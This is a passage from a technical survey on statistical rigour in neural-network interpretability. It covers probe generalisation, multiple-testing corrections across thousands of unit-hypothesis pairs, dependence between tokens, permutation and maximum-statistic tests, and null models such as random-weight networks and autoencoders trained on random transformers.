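Some probes transfer much better. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) finds that probes trained on one kind of grammatical error also work on others, though their accuracy is 7% to 14% higher on the kind they were trained on. In *H-Probes* (2026), probes for positions in a tree that were trained on trees of depth 1 and 2 still work at depths 3 and 4. But *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that its probes perform poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations. *On Calibration of Large Language Models*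 (2026) finds that probes for a model's chance of answering correctly transfer reasonably well to new data in the same domain but not reliably to other domains.

Probes often survive modest changes in the data and often fail after larger ones, and a held-out score from the original dataset is a poor predictor of these failures. In the table, the two probes differ by only 0.09 on familiar data but by as much as 0.49 on unfamiliar data. A better test uses new inputs that separate the hypothesised property from its likely correlates, such as negated sentences for truth or familiar words in unusual grammatical roles for parts of speech.

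## Sampling error and the search over many pairs

A score is an estimate that would differ somewhat in another sample of the same kind of data, and a search through thousands of units tends to pick those whose scores were raised by chance in this sample. Sellam and colleagues acknowledge that their method is a form of data mining that can produce false positives, but they leave most of the problem to later work. Their speed benchmark is large enough to show how serious the problem can get.

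### 194,560 tests

In its largest setting, the benchmark correlates 1,024 units with 190 hypothesis functions, for a total of 194,560 pairs. Researchers usually judge a single correlation by its p-value, the probability of a correlation at least that far from zero if the unit and the hypothesis were unrelated. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. If no unit in the network were related to any hypothesis, about 9,700 pairs would still count as significant by chance.

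*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a study that showed how such practices can produce false findings. Neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations, and the standard analyses of the time found regions of its brain that predicted social emotions.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. A pair then counts as significant only if its p-value is below about 2.6 × 10⁻⁷, and the probability of at least one false positive among all the pairs (the family-wise error rate) is at most 5%.

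That sounds strict, but the threshold is easy to reach with enough data. For $n$ independent inputs and no association, a correlation is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$. A p-value of 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to 5.15 standard deviations. The benchmark has 890,880 symbols, so if they were all independent, the threshold would be

$$|r| > \frac{5.15}{\sqrt{890{,}880}} \approx 0.0055.$$

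A unit with that correlation shares 0.003% of its variance with the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true on 15% of characters, the unit's mean activation on those characters differs from its mean on the others by about 0.015 standard deviations, which is too small a difference to call the unit a detector.

A statistically significant association can be far too small to matter. Hardly any true correlation in a trained network is exactly zero. For example, a unit that tracks position will correlate slightly with everything that tends to occur early in a query. So with enough data, nearly every pair becomes significant, and the useful information is the size of the score and its uncertainty.

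### Overlapping windows and neighbouring symbols

The symbols in the benchmark are not independent. Each record is a window of 30 characters, and a new window starts every five characters, so most characters appear in six windows. Roughly 150,000 characters are distinct, and the rest are near-copies that differ only in how much of the query precedes them in the window.

Neighbouring characters also depend on each other. "Inside a WHERE clause" can be true for dozens of characters in a row, and a recurrent unit's activation often changes slowly. The hypothesis and the activation can therefore change together for a while by chance, and a test that treats each character as independent evidence counts that coincidence dozens of times.

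A standard correction groups the symbols into clusters, such as queries. Let each cluster have $m$ symbols, let $\rho_u$ be the correlation between the unit's activations on two symbols from the same cluster, and let $\rho_h$ be the same for the hypothesis values. If both lists have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their correlation $r$ is the average of the products $u_ih_i$. When the two lists are unrelated and different clusters are independent, its variance is

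$$\operatorname{Var}(r)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}E[u_iu_j]\,E[h_ih_j]=\frac{1+(m-1)\rho_u\rho_h}{n}.$$

Each symbol contributes 1 for its pairing with itself and $\rho_u\rho_h$ for each of the other $m-1$ symbols in its cluster. Independent data would have a variance of $1/n$, so the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho_u\rho_h}.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each query supplied 30 windows, or 900 symbols, and that $\rho_u$ and $\rho_h$ were both 0.3. The 890,880 symbols would then be equivalent to about 10,900 independent ones, and the Bonferroni threshold would rise from 0.0055 to 0.049. If both lists were constant within each query, the effective sample size would be the number of queries. If either list varied independently from symbol to symbol, the product $\rho_u\rho_h$ would be zero and the effective sample size would remain 890,880.

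In long sequences, the dependence usually fades with distance. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* describes a version for this case, which multiplies the two lists' autocovariances at each distance and adds up the products. The same problem arises in brain imaging, where Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019) show in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* that dependence over time biases the standard error of a correlation, and that Fisher's transformation, the usual basis for confidence intervals, no longer stabilises the variance.

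DeepBase uses Fisher's transformation to determine when it has read enough data. By default, it stops once the 95% confidence interval for a correlation is within 0.025 of the estimate. About 6,150 independent symbols, or 205 windows, would be enough, but real windows contain less information than the same number of independent symbols, so the true error is larger than the reported error.

With resampling, the researcher does not need to estimate $\rho_u$ and $\rho_h$. The researcher draws whole queries at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original dataset, and recalculates the score. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores give an interval. For a vision network, the researcher should draw whole images instead of pixels and keep images from the same video together.

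### Neurons that seemed to track value

Slowly changing signals have misled neuroscientists in a very similar setting. In many experiments, an animal repeatedly chooses between two actions and learns which one brings more reward. Researchers estimate the value of each action from the animal's past choices and rewards, then look for neurons whose firing follows one of these values. Between 12% and 40% of neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, seemed to do so.

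*Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) applied the standard analysis to neurons that could not have been tracking action values. Some were simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random. Others were real neurons whose recorded activity was paired with values from unrelated simulated sessions. Slightly under 10% should pass by chance.

| Neurons | Classified as tracking an action's value |
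|---|---|
| Simulated random drift | 42% |
| Motor cortex of a monkey | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats | 23% |
| Basal ganglia of rats | 43% |

Doubling the length of the experiment did not reduce the share of false positives. For randomly drifting neurons, that share should grow with more trials, because the test lowers its threshold as if every trial were independent.

One solution is to compare each neuron with the values from its own session and with those from other sessions. A neuron that tracks value should match its own session better. This test reduced the share of randomly drifting neurons misclassified as tracking value to about 10%, the level expected by chance, but it also detected fewer of the simulated neurons that did track value (29% instead of 42%). In the rat recordings, the share of neurons classified as tracking value fell from 32% to 3.6% with the neurons'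 real sessions and a stricter threshold of 0.01.

Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, disagreed with the wider conclusion. They reanalysed their own recordings with several stricter tests and still found more value neurons than expected by chance in many regions, including parts of the striatum. They also argued that comparing sessions can be too strict. Their sessions all used the same few reward probabilities, in blocks of similar length, so the values in one session often correlated with those in another. Value neurons may well exist, but both groups found that the conventional analysis identifies too many.

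Units in a text network can drift in the same way. A unit whose activation decays slowly from the start of each line would correlate by chance with many hypotheses whose values also change slowly.

### Permutation tests

Comparing a neuron with other sessions is an example of a permutation test. The researcher breaks the link between activations and labels by shuffling, recalculates the score, and repeats this $K$ times. If $s$ is the real score and $s_b$ the score after shuffle $b$, the p-value is

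$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b: s_b\ge s\}}{K+1}.$$

Adding 1 to both the numerator and the denominator of the p-value keeps it valid for a finite number of shuffles and prevents it from being zero (*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, 2026). With 199 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/200, or 0.005.

Shuffling works for any measure, including IoU and AUC, but it has to preserve the dependence within each list. Shuffling single characters would scatter runs of ones, and the shuffled scores would vary too little. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) uses this faulty shuffle deliberately to measure how badly the test fails. In the SQL example, the researcher should give each query the full list of labels from another query of similar length.

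The objection from Shin and colleagues also applies here. If SELECT always opens the query and appears nowhere else, swapping labels between queries changes nothing for that hypothesis, so the p-value is 1. That seems right, because we can't distinguish the keyword from its position in such data.

For a single long text, there are no other documents to swap with. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020) describes a test that slides one list along the other, from $-N$ to $N$ steps, and compares the unshifted score with the shifted ones. This keeps each list intact, but the test requires the sliding list to behave in much the same way from beginning to end.

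Permutation tests need many shuffles when there are many pairs. To reach the Bonferroni threshold for 194,560 pairs, each pair would need about 3.9 million. The maximum-statistic version needs far fewer. After each shuffle, the researcher calculates the scores of all the pairs and keeps only the highest. A thousand shuffles give a thousand maxima, and a real score is significant if it exceeds 95% of them. The family-wise error rate is then about 5%.

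The maximum-statistic permutation test also accounts for correlated units, provided that each shuffle applies to every unit and hypothesis at once. With 1,024 units, one hypothesis and 500 independent inputs, the Bonferroni threshold is a correlation of about 0.18. The maximum-statistic threshold is nearly the same if the units are independent of each other, but it falls to 0.09 if they are all copies of one unit, because there is then only one distinct test. Real layers are somewhere in between, and the test does not require an estimate of how correlated their units are.

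Using the same threshold for all pairs can make the test needlessly strict for common hypotheses. This happens if scores for rare hypotheses vary more by chance and so produce most of the maxima. Converting each score to a p-value, or dividing it by its standard deviation over the shuffles, reduces this problem.

### Accepting some false positives

A researcher who wants a list of promising units may not mind a few mistakes. The false discovery rate is the average share of false positives among the pairs that pass. To keep it below a level $q$, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $i$ for which

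$$p_{(i)}\le \frac{i}{m}\,q,$$

and accepts the first $i$ pairs. If 2,000 of the 194,560 pairs pass with $q=0.05$, the threshold is about 0.0005, which is 2,000 times looser than Bonferroni, and about 100 of the accepted pairs may be false.

The procedure is valid for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version is valid under any dependence, and it divides the threshold by $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1m$, which is about 12.8 for the SQL benchmark. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) uses this version for links between neurons.

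As a rule of thumb, *Assessing imbalance in signed brain networks* (2025) recommends Bonferroni when few tests are expected to be significant and a single false positive would do harm. If many are expected to be significant, Bonferroni may miss too many of them. In *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), however, all the corrections give almost the same result, because the p-values of accepted and rejected candidates differ by several orders of magnitude.

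A false discovery rate describes the whole list of accepted pairs, and the share of false matches can be much higher in part of the list. Suppose 1,960 of the 2,000 accepted pairs are correct matches for easy hypotheses such as spaces, and the other 40 are false matches for nesting depth. Only 2% of the list is false, but every match reported in a paper about nesting depth would be false.

### Recent tests of units

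Many papers still do not correct for the number of tests. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) notes that Bykov and colleagues, who built INVERT, used a p-value threshold of 0.05 without this correction.

Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, don't mention a correction either. They labelled the 64 neurons in one layer of an image classifier and collected images from the web for each label. For 32 neurons, at least 80% of the label's images activated the neuron. They then ran a Mann–Whitney test on held-out images for each of these 32 neurons, and 29 passed at 0.05.

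The paper lists the p-values, so readers can apply the corrections afterwards. With Bonferroni, 26 neurons pass, whether one corrects for 32 tests or for all 64 neurons, and all 29 pass with Benjamini–Hochberg. The missing correction makes little difference here, and the held-back images were a good precaution.

Effect size is a bigger concern. The neuron labelled "fence" passes the test even with Bonferroni correction, but its median activation is 3.07 on fence images and 1.61 on the others. With 20 fence images and many more other images, its test statistic implies an AUC of about 0.72, so an image for another label activates the neuron more strongly than a fence image in more than a quarter of comparisons.

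Tests can also differ in what counts as "no effect", as two studies of TabPFN, a network for tabular data, show. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, test whether a neuron stands out among the others. For each diagnosis code, a neuron's p-value is the share of all neurons with at least as much mutual information with the code. There are 2,304 neurons, so the top one always gets a p-value of 1/2,304, even if they all contain only noise. If every neuron carried the code equally well, none would stand out.

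They also calculate a p-value for selectivity, the share of a neuron's total score that belongs to one code. They take the smaller of the two p-values and multiply it by $2NC$, for $N$ neurons and $C$ codes. The top-ranked neuron has a rank p-value of $1/N$, which this correction raises to $2C$. Since $2C$ is always above 1, significance depends on selectivity alone, as the researchers acknowledge. The p-value for selectivity assumes that a neuron's scores for different codes are independent, which is doubtful when one code is a subcategory of another. The best pair was significant in two of their four prediction tasks.

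Knauer and colleagues later tested whether any association exists between a neuron and a code. They shuffled the patient records, using the same shuffle for all codes to preserve the relations between them, and applied the maximum-statistic correction. Fewer than 1% of neurons had a significant association with a code. For predicting transfer to intensive care, the best pairs involved mental disorders, whereas those in the earlier study involved congenital malformations. The version of TabPFN and the selection of codes had also changed, so the difference may not be due to the tests.

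"Localizing predictive concepts" tests whether units add information about a target beyond what the rest of the layer provides. The target in the paper is DNA activity, but the labels of a hypothesis could be used instead. The method uses one sample of data to group correlated units into a tree. On a second sample, it tests the whole layer, then tests smaller groups only where the larger group containing them was significant. It multiplies the p-value for a group of $|C|$ units out of $M$ by $M/|C|$, so single units get the full Bonferroni correction and larger groups get a milder one.

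This helps when units are nearly redundant. In a simulation with pairs of units that detected strongly correlated patterns, the method located almost every pair with as few as 200 sequences, while testing units one by one required 2,000. In another simulation, some units detected patterns that tended to occur alongside the ones that mattered. Ordinary tests of association almost always selected at least one of these units, whereas the new method kept such errors close to 5%. The units were associated with the target, however, so selecting them is an error only if the claim is that they add information beyond what the other units provide.

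### Why the best score is too high

Even when a unit deserves its place at the top, its score is probably inflated. Suppose that 1,024 independent units have nothing to do with a hypothesis, and there are 500 independent inputs. Each correlation is roughly normal with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{500}\approx0.045$. The probability that all $M$ correlations lie between $-x$ and $x$ is

$$P\big(\max|r|\le x\big)=\big[\,2\Phi(x\sqrt n)-1\,\big]^M,$$

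where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting this to one half gives $x\sqrt n\approx3.40$, so $x\approx0.15$. In half of all such searches, the best unit has an absolute correlation above 0.15, with a p-value below 0.0007 if one forgets about the other 1,023 units. With 190 hypotheses as well, and all pairs independent, the typical maximum is about 0.21.

Picking the best unit also inflates real associations. If all 1,024 units had a true correlation of 0.10, the highest observed correlation would typically be about 0.24. This inflation shrinks as the sample grows, and with 50,000 independent inputs the best of 1,024 unrelated units would reach only 0.015. The inflation depends on the effective sample size, so a few hundred long documents may protect against it less than their number of tokens suggests.

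Choosing the pair on one part of the data and scoring it on another removes the selection bias. A unit unrelated to its hypothesis that scored 0.15 in the search has a 95% chance of scoring between −0.09 and 0.09 on 500 new inputs. A researcher who tests 20 pairs on the new data needs to correct for 20 tests instead of 194,560. The two parts must not share documents, and a researcher who chooses a different pair after seeing the new scores needs fresh data to test it.

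Requiring every pair to pass twice is a weaker safeguard. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) selects small brain regions that reach p < 0.05 in both halves of the data. If the SQL benchmark used this rule and contained no real associations, about 490 pairs (0.25%) would still pass.

### A guarantee for every candidate at once

Yan and colleagues take another approach and bound the error for all candidate hypotheses at once, so that the bound also holds for whichever one wins. For accuracy, they start from Hoeffding's inequality. With $n$ independent inputs, the probability that a measured accuracy is off by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. For the bound to hold for all $|C|$ candidates with probability $1-\delta$, each one may fail with probability $\delta/|C|$. This is the union bound, the same reasoning as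 in the Bonferroni correction. Solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is 0.023. The winner's true accuracy is then within 0.046 of the best candidate's, because the winner's score may be too high by 0.023 while the best candidate's is too low by the same amount.

Other measures effectively use fewer inputs; IoU, for example, uses only those in the union. If 200 of the 10,000 inputs are in the union, the bound is 0.16. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 2,100 inputs in the union, or about 106,000 in total if the same share falls in the union.

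The next table applies the bounds to the common and rare hypotheses from the earlier example, which are true on 5% and 0.1% of inputs, for a unit active on 5% of inputs. It again assumes 10,000 inputs and 1,000 candidates. AUC is computed with the hypothesis as the truth, and its effective number of inputs is $n\beta(1-\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the base rate. Yan and colleagues swap the names recall and precision, so the table gives both.

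| Measure | Effective inputs, common | Bound, common | Effective inputs, rare | Bound, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10,000 | 0.02 | 10,000 | 0.02 |
| IoU | 700 | 0.09 | 501 | 0.10 |
| Recall (precision in Yan and colleagues) | 500 | 0.10 | 500 | 0.10 |
| Precision (recall in Yan and colleagues) | 500 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.73 |
| AUC | 475 | 0.11 | 10 | 0.73 |

The bounds on AUC and on precision (the share of the hypothesis's cases that activate the unit) are useless for the rare hypothesis, because both measures depend on the inputs where the hypothesis is true, and there are only ten. Simulations by Yan and colleagues show the same pattern for a rare concept. The errors of AUC and recall (their term for this share) are much larger than those of IoU and what they call precision.

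Accuracy has the smallest bound, but that is no reason to use it, because a measure may have a small bound only because it barely changes from one hypothesis to the next. The common and rare hypotheses differ in accuracy by only 0.01, much less than the bound, so 10,000 inputs would not reliably tell them apart. Their IoUs, 0.43 and 0.018, differ by far more than the errors their bounds allow.

The number of candidates has little effect on the width of a bound on sampling error, because it enters the bound only through a logarithm. Mu and Andreas searched for formulas of up to ten concepts from a list of 1,105. If each step adds a concept with AND, OR or AND NOT, there are about 5 × 10³⁴ ten-concept formulas. A bound that covers all of them is only 2.8 times as wide as one that covers the single concepts, and it holds however the search chooses a formula.

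These are worst-case bounds, and the actual errors are often smaller. For an accuracy near 0.96, a normal approximation with the same correction gives 0.008 instead of 0.023. On output units of an image classifier, AUC converged much faster than the other measures tested, probably because these units separate their classes so well. But the bounds assume independent inputs, so they are far too optimistic when applied to pixels or neighbouring tokens.

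### Sets of candidate concepts

Sometimes several hypotheses fit a unit about equally well, and reporting only the winner hides this. Yan and colleagues therefore produce a set of concepts for each unit:

1. Draw inputs from the probing dataset with replacement to make a new dataset of the same size.
2. Find the best concept for the unit on the new dataset.
3. Repeat this 100 times and count how often each concept wins.
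4. Add concepts to the set, starting with the most frequent, until together they account for at least 95 wins.

The repetitions add only modestly to the running time, because the network processes each input just once. With CLIP-Dissect, 100 repetitions added about 30%.

The labels were much more stable in some networks than in others. The table shows how often the most frequent concept was chosen as the label, and the average number of concepts needed to cover 90% of the runs.

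| Network | Network Dissection, top concept | Concepts needed | CLIP-Dissect, top concept | Concepts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79% | 2.1 | 67% | 3.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91% | 1.3 | 51% | 5.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 28% | 7.0 | 54% | 5.6 |

For ConvNeXt-Base, a single label from Network Dissection is close to arbitrary, since the typical winner loses in most of the repetitions.

Yan and colleagues also give a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right concept. They assume that this concept is among the candidates and that its true score exceeds every other candidate's by some margin. If the set omits the right concept, that concept can have won only the few runs that the set does not cover. They then treat the number of wins as binomial, as if the runs were independent and had the same chance of success.

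But all 100 runs resample the same dataset. If that dataset happens to favour the wrong concept by a wide margin, nearly every run will pick that concept, and the set may contain no other. More runs make the counts more precise but add no information about inputs outside the dataset. The theorem and its proof also give different formulas, with $p$ and $1-p$ swapped. The sets are useful for finding labels that depend on a few inputs, but the proof does not establish the stated probability that a set contains the right concept.

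## Null models: what would a network without the mechanism score?

A permutation test can show that a unit and a hypothesis are related, but not that training contributed to the relationship. Before training, when its weights are random, a network already matches some hypotheses well.

Suppose a layer in the SQL network has 500 units, and each unit gives its own random number to each of the 32 characters. If spaces make up 15% of the text and the other characters are equally common, the best of the 500 units will typically have a correlation of about 0.8, positive or negative, with the hypothesis "this character is a space". That unit really does give spaces an unusual number, so the correlation isn't sampling error. More data won't reduce it, and it would survive any correction for multiple tests.

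A linear probe on the same layer does even better. Each character has 500 random numbers, so any function of the current character can be written exactly as a weighted sum of the units. A probe could detect spaces, digits or vowels without error in a network that has learned nothing. A null model is a system known to lack the suspected mechanism, and analysing it in exactly the same way gives a more demanding comparison than random guessing.

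Sellam and colleagues compared an English-to-German translation network with an untrained network of the same architecture. They fitted probes with an L2 penalty to all 1,000 units of the encoder. The untrained network scored high on some simple hypotheses, such as full stops, but low on almost all the higher-level ones. The trained network scored far higher on several parts of speech and on noun and verb phrases.

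Correlating units one at a time gave high correlations only in the trained network, which had units for full stops and commas and one that tracked sentence length. The probe could find full stops in the untrained network, but no single unit there matched them closely, probably because an untrained recurrent unit mixes the current word with earlier ones. The comparison included only one untrained network, so it doesn't show how much scores vary among random networks.

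### Which null model to use

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer looks up a vector for each token (the token's embedding) and passes it through a series of blocks, which combine it with information from other tokens. Randomising different parts of this process isolates different contributions to the score. The table shows the main options, all of which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends.

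| Null model | What it keeps | What a better score for the real network suggests | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | the trained network | the activations are related to the labels | units and probes |
| Random weights throughout | inputs and architecture | training contributed to the match | units and probes |
| Random blocks over trained embeddings | inputs, architecture and embeddings | the trained blocks contributed | units and probes |
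| One block with new random weights | everything except that block | that block's training contributed | units and probes |
| Random rotation of a layer | the information in the layer | the match is specific to individual units | units |
| Partly trained checkpoint | some of the training | later training contributed | units and probes |

A rotation replaces each unit with a random weighted sum of all the units in the layer, while preserving lengths and angles. If $x$ is the list of activations, $w$ the weights of a probe and $R$ the rotation, then

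$$w\cdot x=(Rw)\cdot(Rx).$$

A linear probe with weights $w$ on the original layer makes the same predictions as a probe with weights $Rw$ on the layer rotated by $R$. An L2 penalty doesn't change this, because $w$ and $Rw$ have the same L2 norm. A rotation is therefore useless as a null for an ordinary linear probe. It does affect a probe with an L1 penalty or a limit on the number of units, since $Rw$ usually has many more non-zero weights than $w$.

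A random rotation can greatly lower the best single-unit score. Suppose that a layer has 500 uncorrelated units with equal variance, and that one of them matches the hypothesis perfectly. After the rotation, the best of the 500 new units will typically have a correlation of only about 0.14 with the hypothesis. If instead the direction that carries the hypothesis accounts for half of the layer's total variance, and the rest is spread evenly over the other directions, half of the rotated units would have a correlation of at least 0.56. A fairly high score for one original unit would then be weak evidence that there is anything special about that unit.

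*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for features in the individual raw dimensions of three language models, then runs the same search on versions of the models with random weights.

| Model | Score, trained | Score, random | Random-network features scoring at least 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

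The scores are AUCs, so guessing would give 0.5. Trained networks clearly score higher than random ones, but the random Qwen network still achieves more than a third of the trained model's margin above 0.5. The paper attributes this to similarities between input embeddings that survive the random layers. Choosing the best of many dimensions could also have raised the scores. The control used one random seed per model, so, like the translation experiment, it can't show how much scores vary between random networks.

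Checkpoints, copies of a network saved during training, can help show when a match arose. Sellam and colleagues examined a SQL network at three points. It predicted the next character correctly 1.1% of the time before training, 41% after one pass through the training data and 45% after four. It already seemed to have learned the basic SQL clauses after the first pass. A late checkpoint would be a poor null for those clauses because it may already contain the mechanism, but it could still help show whether later training improved the match.

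### How many random networks are enough?

With $B$ null networks, a researcher can calculate a p-value as in a permutation test, using networks in place of shuffles: $p=(1+k)/(B+1)$, where $k$ is the number of null networks that score at least as well as the real one. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, which is 0.048 for 20 networks and 0.0099 for 100. Either number of networks is enough for a single test at the 0.05 level. With a Bonferroni correction, 100 networks are enough for five tests but not six, because $0.05/6$ is less than 0.0099. They are too few even to test each of the twelve layers of a small language model separately.

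For the 194,560 pairs in the SQL benchmark, the Bonferroni correction would require about 3.9 million random networks, the same as the number of shuffles a permutation test would need. Shuffles and rotations can reuse recorded activations, but every random network has to process the probing dataset again. With 100 networks, even under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a pair that outscored all of them would pass only if at least 38,500 other pairs did too.

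Repeating the whole search on each null network and keeping only the best score, as in the maximum-statistic permutation test, is more practical. The search then counts as one test, and 100 networks are plenty. This also avoids matching units between networks, since unit 12 of a random network has no special relation to unit 12 of the trained one. The scores need to be on a comparable scale first, or easy hypotheses such as spaces will set the threshold for all the others. Keeping the best unit for each of the 190 hypotheses separately would leave 190 tests, which require 3,799 networks under Bonferroni correction.

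Shuffling labels can run into the same limit when there are few of them. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the neurons most specific to a label in audio are also specific to it in text. The test permuted whole labels, such as "angry" and "happy". Speaker gender had only two labels, so there were only two possible arrangements, including the real one. The smallest possible p-value was therefore 0.5, and gender could not be tested in any of the three models.

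Some studies instead report $Z$, the number of standard deviations by which the real score exceeds the mean of the null scores. $Z$ can distinguish a narrow margin from a huge one when both have a p-value of 0.0099. But 100 networks provide very little information about how often random networks produce extreme scores, so it isn't safe to use the normal distribution to convert a $Z$ of 25 into a tiny p-value.

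### Sentiment, parts of speech and places

"The Dead Salmons" first runs a randomly initialised version of the language model BERT on 300 sentences from film reviews and averages the activations over each sentence. Some combinations of activations correlate with whether the review is positive at p < 0.05, and a probe predicts the sentiment better than chance. According to the paper, the correlations probably wouldn't survive a correction for multiple tests.

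The paper's other experiments are harder to dismiss as artifacts of multiple testing, because their effects are large compared with guessing. Each compares probes on a trained network with the same probes on 100 random versions of it, using ten-fold cross-validation.

The sentiment probes used the average activations of each layer of BERT on 1,000 sentences. Every layer of the trained network beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from the random networks. If the threshold was the usual 0.05, at least five of the 100 random networks must have done as well as each trained layer. A random network can score this well because words such as "awful" and "wonderful" still produce distinctive activations, and the probe learns from its training data which ones indicate a good review.

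This analysis provides little evidence that BERT learned about sentiment during training, although it would look convincing next to a guessing baseline. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. The trained network's advantage tended to grow in later layers, and 1,000 sentences may be too few to detect a modest gain. Averaging over all the words can also hide what the network computed at particular positions.

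The second experiment tested parts of speech on 500 sentences, with one probe per layer. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as in earlier work, and only those layers scored significantly above the random networks. The gains over the random networks were also much smaller than the gains over a baseline that always guesses the most common tag. This is because, as in control tasks, a probe that can identify the word can memorise its usual tag. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack information about parts of speech, because much of that information is available from the embeddings and is still present after random layers.

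The third experiment tested whether a probe could predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a language model, Pythia-160M, on their names. This time the null networks kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the blocks. The score was $R^2$, the share of the variation in coordinates that the probe explains. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations above guessing. This is plausible because parts of a place's name often indicate its region.

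Passing the embeddings through random blocks reduced $R^2$ to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained network scored slightly higher than this null, and by the final layers the gap was about 25 standard deviations. A modest improvement can produce such a large $Z$ if the random networks all have nearly the same score. A researcher who compared the last layer only with guessing would have credited the blocks with geographic information that was mostly in the embeddings already.

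### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders complicate null models because they are trained too. Even when the language model has random weights, an autoencoder trained on its activations can find regularities that come from the text.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained model with four alternatives:

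- a version with all weights replaced by random ones that have the same mean and variance in each weight matrix;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place;
- the model's actual weights before training;
- a control that uses the trained model but gives each token a new random vector every time it occurs.

A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, and the descriptions were scored in another round of prompts by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. In many settings, the three random models scored about as well as the trained one, while the control was near chance. For the largest model, the trained and random results overlapped in the layers tested. Reconstruction quality was often similar too. The random models whose weights matched the scale of the trained weights were closer to the trained model than the one with its original starting weights, so the result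 depends on how the researcher draws the random weights.

An obvious explanation is that features active on a single token are very easy to describe. In the random versions of the largest model, the sampled features included ones for "trainers", "papers" and "small". Such a feature needs only a consistent vector for each token, which a random network provides and the control doesn't. More generally, suppose an activation vector is a sum of a few directions out of many, $x=Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx=(WD)z$. The directions change, but the same few entries of $z$ are active, so an autoencoder may still find them. Real networks also have non-linear steps, and in toy experiments Heap and colleagues found that random networks could even make activations easier to describe as a sum of a few directions.

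In the trained model, feature activations were spread more widely over different tokens in later layers, while in the random models the spread stayed low. Random-model features that responded to many tokens usually had poor descriptions, but some such features in the trained model had good ones. An average score over all features hides this difference.

Critics replied that this was already known. In 2023, Anthropic researchers had trained an autoencoder on a one-layer model with random weights and found many single-token features, but could not make much sense of the others. In that experiment, description scores did separate the trained model from the random one. Heap and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the gap was also wider in their smaller models. They claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that autoencoders find something of interest in trained networks, and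 that claim holds up well against the replies.

Later work supports this. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) found that autoencoders explained about the same share of the variance in Pythia-70M's activations before and after training. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the comparison on GPT-2 and again found that descriptions of random-network features can score high. But they also trained many autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights, to see whether the same features reappeared. On the trained GPT-2, 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, while a far smaller share did on the random one.

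Stability therefore separated the two networks where description scores could not, but it doesn't directly measure meaning. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and each autoencoder had 16,384 features, so different runs on a random network may have picked different tokens.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model trained but restricted what the autoencoder could learn, by fixing some of its weights at random values or keeping them close to their random starting point. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. When probes used only a few features, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. This suggests that learning the features freely adds little to these scores. However, the version kept close to its starting point still allows each feature's direction to turn by up to 37 degrees,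 which leaves a lot of room for learning in a space with thousands of dimensions.

### Four kinds of failure

A null model can expose a bad inference, but it can't repair every kind. "The Dead Salmons" distinguishes four ways in which an explanation of a network can fail:

- **Estimation error:** the result would change with another sample or random seed, or disappear after a correction for multiple tests.
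- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when a linear probe tries to predict an exclusive-or.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well, such as "inside SELECT" and "among the first six characters" when every query starts with SELECT.
- **A mismatch between score and claim:** for example, a researcher reports that a network computes parts of speech because a probe can predict them.

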